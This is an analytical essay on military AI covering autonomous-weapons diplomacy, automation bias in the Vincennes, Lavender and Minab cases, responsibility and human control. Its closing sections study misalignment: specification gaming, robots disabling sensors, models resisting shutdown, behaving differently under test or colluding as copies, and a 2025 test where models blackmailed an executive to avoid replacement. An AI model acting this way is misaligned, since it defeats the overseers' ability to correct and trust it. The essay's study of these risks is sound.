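Only part of this comes from competition between states. Secrecy and access to other people's money would let an army buy bad AI even if it had no rivals, and a government could address both without foreign agreement. The threat to exercises' budgets is also hard for a strict determinist to explain. If competition forced armies to adopt AI, their leaders wouldn't have to punish units that were slow to adopt it. Dafoe could answer that the leaders anticipate a defeat their subordinates don't yet fear. That may be true, but nobody outside the Pentagon can easily check.

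Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, explains American work on autonomous weapons mainly by ideas. In Sherman's account, the norms that diplomats and campaigners have built up against such weapons conflict with those of the defence world, where people feel a duty to innovate and share a belief that future wars will inevitably involve these weapons. On this explanation, the belief that competition leaves no choice helps to produce the weapons. Sherman's explanation is hard to distinguish from Dafoe's theory, because an accurate fear of China and a shared story about China would lead to many of the same documents.

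It is also doubtful that each state fully controls its own weapons. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) points out that private companies now do most of the work on AI, so governments need their skill but can't easily direct it. Strict rules give a government more control but make the companies less useful. Fast technical change pushes governments to leave companies alone, while rivalry with other states pushes them to take charge. Johansen and Kruck find that the United States has gone back and forth between these approaches for decades. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic looks like another case of this, since competition with China makes the Pentagon want the best models, which belong to companies with their own views.

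### Geneva, November 2026

On November 21, 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They had earlier used the convention to ban blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia said existing law already covered these weapons. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

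Russia had held up the agenda on the first day. At the end, it refused even the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead that experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and they left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a significant step forward. The Red Cross had wanted binding rules and regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Associated Press judged that the effort had stalled.

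American policy is moving faster than the Geneva talks. The Pentagon's 2023 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders considerable discretion. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts. According to DefenseScoop, an internal memo of November 30, nine days after the Geneva decision, set October 1, 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. The experts in Geneva will still have more than a year of drafting left on that date.

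Two of the most powerful states at Geneva opposed a mandate for binding rules, and neither said it would give up autonomous weapons if it could trust the other. They may expect to benefit from these weapons, like the state in the game that valued both sides dropping approval at 3.5. Or they may want a ban but see no way to verify one, and prefer not to admit it. Either motive would lead to the same outcome, so Geneva does not prove that competition has escaped every state's control. An offer to accept strict inspections would be good evidence that a state feels trapped, but neither has made one.

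The 98 states could go ahead without the others, as most countries did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it still greatly reduced the trade in mines and their use. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the treaty has also become a test of Dafoe's theory. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, announced in 2025 that they were leaving because Russia had mines and they didn't. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

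## People who approve what a machine recommends

Diplomats in Geneva have argued for years about whether a person should have to approve each attack. Such a rule would achieve little if the person approved almost everything a computer recommended. A case like this can fit both framings. A person made the decision, so a defender of the tool framing can name who was responsible, but the computer's recommendation may have largely determined that decision.

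People have formal control of an attack if the rules give them the authority to approve or stop it. They have effective control if they would probably stop a bad attack, such as one on a school, and let a sound one go ahead. An officer who signs every order unread has formal control only. Four tests help to tell the two apart:

- Did the person have enough time to examine this target?
- Did they have information about the target that didn't come from the machine's own conclusion?
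- Could they refuse without somebody overruling them or punishing them for the delay?
- Did they know when the system tends to fail?

### The *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving to attack. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of the possible threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

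The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a powerful radar to computers. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later examined the system's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to receive signals from the area around the airport, where there was a military aircraft. After somebody called the aircraft on the radar an F-14, other men reported that it was descending and speeding up. Fogarty's report suggested that stress had led them to unconsciously distort the data.

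In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer presents the downing of the airliner as a case of sailors who wouldn't challenge a computer. But Fogarty found that the computer had measured the airliner's height and speed correctly, so the crew would have done better to trust it. Aegis made that harder than necessary because its large screens didn't show altitude, and an operator had to compare numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

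Rogers passes one of the four tests easily, because he was free to hold his fire. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had seen the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. Rogers had little time, and the people who passed him his ship's correct information had misread it. Nobody in the control room realised that the military code might belong to a different aircraft. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the opposite problem, because their computer had misclassified a friendly aircraft.

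### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it does not flag. Kahn (2025) stresses in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that people may do this even when other evidence contradicts the machine. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator and gave some of them a computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

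In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that giving officers a one-day course on AI could make them rely on it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers.

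More recent experiments use chatbots, which can defend a wrong answer in fluent prose. Defense One (2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School which found that users spent less and less time checking results, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave about 1,400 people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot they could consult was right. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Defense One also cites a Princeton paper which found that chatbots that flatter their users give them false confidence and reinforce the views they already hold.

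Wharton's figures may help explain why an organisation would still adopt such a system. Suppose the chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, however often it is right. If it is right in a share r of cases, average accuracy changes by 25r − 15(1 − r) points, which is positive whenever r is above 37.5%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points. An officer who looked only at the average would see an improvement, even though people do worse than before when the chatbot is wrong and someone needs to catch the mistake. The effects may differ in a targeting cell, whose members, unlike people solving puzzles on a website, have training and colleagues who can object.

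### Lavender and the Gospel

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the Israeli army used two systems to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what is publicly known about how officers used them comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

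The army has been fairly open about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021. The army attacked about half of those. Officers still approved the targets, but Abraham's sources described a "factory" in which commanders cared more about the number of targets than their quality.

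The claims about Lavender rest on six anonymous intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed for an April 2024 article. They told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked several hundred of the names and found about 90% correct, and then, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers treat the list much like an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man, and said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. Sources also said that early in the war the army had allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

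At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, though the error rate depends on whom the army counted as a militant. Checking for a man's voice or face would have caught few of these mistakes, because many of the people wrongly listed were men, such as police officers, relatives of militants, or people with a militant's name or nickname. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the people listed it attacked.

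The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. This partly fits what the six officers told Abraham, since analysts could investigate each name in the ranked database or simply treat it as a list of people to kill. The dispute is mainly about which they did. Six insiders who agree on the details are substantial evidence, but only the army's records could settle the matter, and the army hasn't released them.

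Keating presents Lavender as a case of people relying too much on AI. If the sources are right, the reviewing officers had very little effective control over who died. But automation bias may explain less of this than it seems to, because their commanders decided to go ahead after seeing a 10% error rate, and also decided how much checking to require and how many civilians a strike could kill. The reviewers' loss of control was largely a result of policy, as one would expect if military technology is a tool.

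### The school in Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, now combines many kinds of intelligence and helps plan attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the system helped choose targets and weapons for the campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

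American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone had to review each target, because many teams worked in parallel and could have prepared targets beforehand.

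On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Anyone with satellite images could have seen that the site had changed. The school stood on what had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017.

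Most of what is known about the American side comes from unnamed officials. In March, one of them told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released its findings. According to members of Congress, investigators had submitted a report in April, but Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had kept it. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that leaders never ordered a full intelligence review, which the military almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review.

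Several news organisations have described what went wrong, and their accounts mostly fit together:

- In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database. The Decoder attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times.
- Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", according to Cohen.
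- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these officials reviewed the site.
- Maven helped staff do in minutes checks that used to take hours, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

The last two points come from a Bloomberg investigation, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration. The headline goes further than the findings, in which AI is only one of several causes. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

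These reports differ on whether this was automation bias. If staff assumed that Maven would warn them and it didn't, they made the same mistake as the students who stopped watching their gauges. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. If so, the machine gave a correct warning and people overrode it. Both accounts could be true of different people, since a commander may have dismissed alerts that other staff never saw.

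Whichever account is right, the people who approved the strike did badly on at least two of the four tests, because they had little time and their information repeated an old mistake. Senior commanders could have refused, but that would have slowed the opening attack. It isn't publicly known whether junior staff could have refused.

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that since the strike, Palantir has given Maven a way to recheck targets for disqualifying evidence. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. The new checks should help if they use recent satellite images or other fresh evidence, but they could also give reviewers another reason not to examine the evidence themselves.

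Semafor also makes a point about volume, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose analysts propose 100 targets a week, 4 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 2 of the errors. The army then makes 98 strikes, 2 of them wrong. A new system proposes 1,000 targets a week, 20 of them wrong, but the hurried reviewers catch only 4. Now 16 of the 996 strikes are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 2.0% to 1.6%, so the army can honestly call the system more accurate, although the army now makes eight times as many wrong strikes.

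Maven's accuracy in practice is hard to establish. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and recognising objects wasn't the main problem at Minab. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of the system in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the system was introduced, but that doesn't prove the system caused the increase.

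Even perfect targeting would not have given the United States control of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz.

### What the analyst's chatbot did

The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, described in the opening section, also came out of the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) gave the original account for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Keating wrote that their article left unclear how the analyst had used AI, but other outlets' summaries of the article give the main steps.

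An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers normally treat that format as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Just before the operation to seize the ship, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it.

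This account rests entirely on anonymous sources. Four told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

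The officers preparing the boarding had the authority to refuse, and they did. The incident is therefore some evidence that human checks work, though they worked late. The main weakness was that the officers lacked information. An officer who knows that chatbots invent things can allow for it only if he or she knows a chatbot was involved, and the second use of AI removed the signs of the first. A military source told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

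### The responsibility gap

In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it and the machine.
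3. The designers aren't responsible if they warned users of the risk, or if the machine's choices were of a kind they couldn't predict.
4. The officer isn't responsible, because the machine chose the target and the officer's orders didn't determine its choice.
5. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

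Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who act for themselves but aren't fully responsible for what they do.

Most critics attack the third and fourth premises. They argue that an officer who sends out a weapon knowing it may pick the wrong target is responsible for taking that risk, like one who fires artillery into a town without checking who lives there. So is a designer who hid the risk or failed to test for it. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when a ship runs aground. Sparrow thought the comparison with artillery worked only if the weapon wasn't really making its own choices.

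In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller challenged the first premise instead. Engineers build bridges to an agreed standard. If a bridge that meets it collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, but it still wasn't wrong to build it. Regulators could similarly set a maximum error rate for weapons. This moves responsibility to whoever sets the standard. People who use a bridge have at least some say in how safe it should be, but it is hard to imagine the people being bombed agreeing to the standard for weapons.

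The argument doesn't apply directly to Lavender, Maven or the ship, because people approved each decision. Sparrow is cautious about calling current weapons autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he discusses a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians while homing in on gas tanks at a filling station. He isn't convinced it was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen that kind of target and pointed the drone at that station.

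The Minab strike raises a more ordinary issue, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. Many people contributed to the strike, from the analyst who filed a note in the wrong system to whoever gave final approval, and some of them could not have foreseen the result. This is a reason to divide responsibility among them rather than to conclude that nobody is responsible.

Critics of the loss-of-control framing worry that talk of runaway machines excuses the people who approve a machine's recommendations. The worry has some basis, since Semafor describes a rush to blame AI for Minab before anyone had much evidence about its role. If the public believes that a computer chose the school, it has less reason to ask why commanders ignored warnings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) more usefully treats the outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws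 of war require of people.

Naming a human approver can hide just as much. In October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, EconoTimes reported. That may well be true, but it leaves open why that person had minutes rather than hours and whether anything on the screen looked wrong. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the people who designed and bought the system. The term would fit a lieutenant who had to approve a Lavender target in 20 seconds well, but not a general who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

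An inquiry can avoid both mistakes by asking who could have changed the result, and when. The navy disciplined nobody for the *Vincennes* shootdown, but in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. A state can answer for a wrongful death even if no court convicts anyone, although compensation alone gives commanders little reason to be careful.

### Meaningful human control

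The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Under its definition, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have such control. The group said that the technology should be predictable and reliable, the user should understand the system and the place where it will operate, people should be able to intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions that are more abstract. The system must respond to the reasons that ought to matter, such as the presence of children, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

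Governments haven't agreed on what counts as "meaningful human control," and the United States has resisted the phrase in favor of the Pentagon directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment." American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control. A person may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

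Kahn defends this flexibility with the example of a fighter being catapulted from an aircraft carrier. In its manual, the navy tells F/A-18 pilots to stay "out of the loop" during the launch, because the computer handles it better and grabbing the stick makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. The example works well for tasks with a clear right answer, which engineers can test thousands of times. Judging whether a building in Minab is a school is different, because the facts can change after the test and nobody can repeat the strike.

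On the *Vincennes*, a person controlled the decision to fire, which would surely have counted as human judgement under American rules. Meaningful control would have required more, mainly a display that showed at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. A rule against chasing gunboats near a civilian flight path could perhaps have given Rogers much more time, but no other rule could have.

For Lavender, meaningful control would require officers to see the evidence for each name and have time to look for mistakes. If each review took half an hour instead of 20 seconds, reviewing 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours. An army with enough analysts could do this, but it would lose much of the speed it built the system for. The American standard, if Israel had applied it, might have allowed quick approval as long as senior officers had judged the list reliable enough.

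The two standards differ less at Minab, because ignoring warnings about old data is poor judgement under either. But the American directive governs weapons that select or attack targets, and Maven is software that helps people choose them. A missile that flies to the coordinates somebody entered can comply with the directive even if a school is at those coordinates. Meaningful control can also become a formality if it covers only the moment of attack, because most of what went wrong at Minab happened before then.

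Neither standard would have covered the report about the Chinese ship, because a chatbot that reads cargo lists isn't a weapon. It would have been simpler and more useful to require analysts to mark the AI-produced parts of a report and attach the evidence. The officers preparing to board could then have checked the evidence before the aircraft took off.

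## AI systems that pursue goals of their own

Norbert Wiener was thinking of a real machine when he warned that machines could learn to outplay their makers. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that after eight to ten hours of practice a computer could play draughts better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener connected this with an old religious puzzle, and *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* quotes a passage in which he asks how God could play a serious game against the Devil, who owes all his powers to God. Wiener answered that a creator who isn't all-powerful may well lose.

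Norbert Wiener worried in particular about machines that planned wars. A machine that had learned from war games would do whatever scored well in them. If the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, he wrote in 1960, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. Something similar happened in the 2026 wargame, where the rules rewarded escalation and the language models nearly always escalated.

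Researchers now call this problem misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals different from those its makers or users intended. The torpedo that sank the *Tang* was faulty but not misaligned, because it wasn't pursuing a different goal.

### The argument that AI is different

People who think AI breaks with the history of weapons usually argue along these lines:

1. A tool has no goals.
2. Some AI systems choose their own means and intermediate goals.
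3. These can diverge from what users want.
4. Users may be unable to notice the divergence or to correct it.
5. So AI can escape its users' control in a way that no machine gun could.

A "goal" can mean an outcome that a system tends to bring about across many situations, whether or not the system has feelings or awareness. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, since it turns towards an aircraft's engine whichever way the pilot flies. Its designers chose both the goal and the only method it has. By contrast, an AI agent told to repair a large program may search for documents, write tests and install other software without anyone having to list those steps.

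The third step requires no unusual assumptions. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* mentions simulated creatures that "learned to walk" by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics, and robots that disabled their own sensors so that they would not detect any more work. In both cases the programmers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted.

Some intermediate goals would be useful for almost any task. An agent can usually get more done with more access and time, and it can't finish anything after someone switches it off. A system might therefore resist shutdown without fearing death. This reasoning doesn't show that real systems resist, and developers can train them to accept being switched off.

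Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Software does unwanted things every day, and people notice and fix them. The essay on technological control criticizes some of Wiener's successors for assuming a machine that can foresee every countermeasure and get around every barrier. That assumption rules out a solution in advance. Testing is the way to find out whether users can notice and correct a particular system's unwanted behavior.

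### What could be done and what is to be done

Chin and colleagues argue that new tools of war used to change only what armies could do, while AI also affects "what is to be done, and how." A bomber lets an air force reach a distant city, whereas AI can influence which city it attacks. One of their examples is William Taylor, an American major general who consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers.

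The Soviet Union once used a computer for a similar kind of judgement. In 1981 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad counted lit windows in government ministries at night and looked for unusual activity at blood banks. A computer model also compared the strength of the two superpowers, using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. According to a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisers, the model set American strength at 100. Soviet analysts thought their country would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

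RYAN's computer could help persuade leaders that they needed to prepare for war, which makes it hard to argue that older tools changed only what armies could do. A defender of that claim could reply that the computer made no recommendations. People chose its data and weights, and other people could read both. Much of the alarm also came from people. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues reported ominous signs they didn't believe in because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence.

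A narrower version of the claim still holds, because older systems influenced decisions through rules that people had written, while a large AI model may reach a recommendation in a way that nobody can follow. Chin and colleagues also conceded in July 2026 that there was no evidence yet of AI driving humanity towards war. CNN's report on the Chinese ship, published two months later, came closer to such evidence than anything before it, but the chatbot in that case made a mistake, and nobody has suggested that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

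### Elephants, mercenaries and slave soldiers

In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the military theorist Zweibelson (2023) claims that for more than forty centuries humans made every decision in war and technology remained their tool, but that future weapons may "decide against what we wish". However, armies have often depended on animal and human fighters that could also decide against their commanders' wishes.

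In 207 BC a Roman army defeated the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal at the Metaurus river in Italy. The Roman historian Livy says that the drivers of Hasdrubal's elephants killed more of the animals than the Romans did. Each driver carried a chisel and a mallet, and if his elephant went wild and charged its own side, he hammered the chisel in between its ears, where the head joins the neck. The story may not be true, since Livy wrote almost two hundred years later and the earlier historian Polybius, who also described the battle, doesn't mention the chisels. But it describes an off switch for a weapon with a will of its own. The switch would have worked partly because an elephant couldn't know what the chisel was for, and partly because the animal had no plan. It panicked from pain or noise, and its driver could roughly predict when.

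Mercenaries can make their own plans, and some have turned against the states that hired them. After Carthage lost its first war with Rome in 241 BC, it tried to pay its roughly 20,000 foreign soldiers less than it had promised. They rebelled, many of Carthage's Libyan subjects joined them, and the fighting lasted more than three years and nearly destroyed the city. In 1447 the new republic of Milan hired Francesco Sforza to defend it against Venice. He instead made a deal with Venice, besieged Milan and became its duke in 1450. In June 2023 the Wagner company, which Russia had armed and paid to fight in Ukraine, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the mutiny within a day or so.

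Egypt's Mamluks may be the closest parallel to AI, because their masters trained them from boyhood. Sultans bought boys, many from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and spent years training them as cavalry. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied heavily on his Mamluks, and they served him well. In 1250, after he died, they killed his son and heir, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Their training had made them loyal to the man who bought them but not to his successor.

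Soldiers have always been able to escape control by pursuing goals of their own. AI may be able to do this too, and no machine gun could, but comparing AI only with machine guns makes it sound more unusual than it is. A manufactured weapon with this ability would be new, and its makers could copy it thousands of times.

### How armies controlled their agents

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a city, hires an agent, such as a mercenary captain, to act on its behalf. The agent also has goals of its own, and knows more than the principal about what it is doing. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied this idea to governments and their armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003).

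A simple version fits in one line. Let g be what the agent would gain by disobeying, p the chance that the principal catches and punishes it, and F the cost of the punishment to the agent. A purely selfish agent obeys as long as

pF ≥ g.

Suppose a captain could earn 1,000 ducats by betraying a city, but would forfeit property there worth 5,000 if caught. He stays loyal if the city has at least a one in five chance of catching him. Milan could not deter Sforza this way because he stood to gain a duchy, and once he had the strongest army in the area, nobody could punish him. As an agent becomes more powerful, it has more to gain from betrayal and is less likely to be punished, so threats work worst against the agents that matter most.

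Governments therefore tried to influence what soldiers wanted as well as what they feared. They paid soldiers regularly, chose officers with families and property at home, and taught loyalty from the first day of training. They sent inspectors or political commissars to watch commanders, and they split power among rival forces. From the 1960s the United States also put coded locks on many of its nuclear weapons so that a crew couldn't fire them on its own. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre calls the difficulty with such locks the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president gives the order and never work otherwise, and safeguards against unauthorised use can interfere with authorised use.

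These controls can make an army worse at fighting. Saddam Hussein feared coups and kept his officers under tight political control. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge found that parts of Iraq's army fought much better late in its war with Iran, after he had loosened that control.

Limiting what an agent can reach is the remedy that carries over best to AI. A system with no connection to a missile can't launch it, whatever its goals. But every restriction also makes the AI less useful to the army that bought it.

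Testing should work better on AI than on people in one respect. A developer can run a model through the same simulated crisis ten thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a human commander. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, much as a disloyal captain may behave well until he has a real opportunity.

Punishment and pay, which are used to control people, are poorly suited to controlling AI systems. A developer can retrain or delete a model, but nobody knows whether the prospect of either would make the model more obedient.

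Dividing power among several AI agents loses much of its value if they are copies of the same model. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, each of whom has an independent 10% chance of joining. The chance that all ten join is one in ten billion. If the officers are instead ten copies of one model with the same information, they may all make the same choice, which would raise the chance to close to 10%. An army could use models from different companies, but those models learn from much of the same text, so their failures may not be independent either.

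Chin and colleagues suggest treating an AI system a little like a new employee. An organisation would give it more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and demote it if it did worse than whatever it had replaced. This is a sensible way to find out what a system can do, but it is less useful for predicting what the system would do with much more power, because a system that behaves well in a limited role hasn't yet had the chance to seize a larger one.

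Chin and colleagues also note that people use common sense to fill gaps in the instructions they receive, and that AI systems often lack it. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre of 1980. Many people thought the promotion's slogan mocked the country's democracy movement, and the chief executive lost the job. According to the company's inquiry, an employee had allegedly asked an AI tool for a phrase that rhymed with an existing slogan, and the tool had produced a catchy one.

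Scharre has a similar worry about ambiguous military orders. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was less sure, since the language models she had talked to seemed to know plenty about nuclear crises, including what was at stake. If she is right, ignorance may be easier to fix than the problem Milan had with Sforza, who knew what the city wanted and acted against it.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject the view that it is an agent that might turn against its employer. They argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.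 They present this as the most likely course rather than a certainty.

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't depend on giving AI the right goals. Its methods of control include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong. They also include "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Several of these methods carry over from armies. People who worry about misalignment mostly want the same controls, so the dispute is largely about whether they will be enough.

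*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, says it is "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Despite rejecting that view, it says Narayanan and Kapoor may have the right policies, and it warns the United States against slowing its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work.

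For weapons, the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor make for armed forces matters more than their general argument. Sullivan quotes them as saying that military AI has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis." Their optimism depends heavily on cautious buyers, legal liability and outside scrutiny, all of which Sullivan finds weak in armed forces. Their argument is therefore least reassuring about weapons, though it does show that armies have methods of control if they choose to use them.

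### What tests of recent models have found

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair in about 80% or more of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

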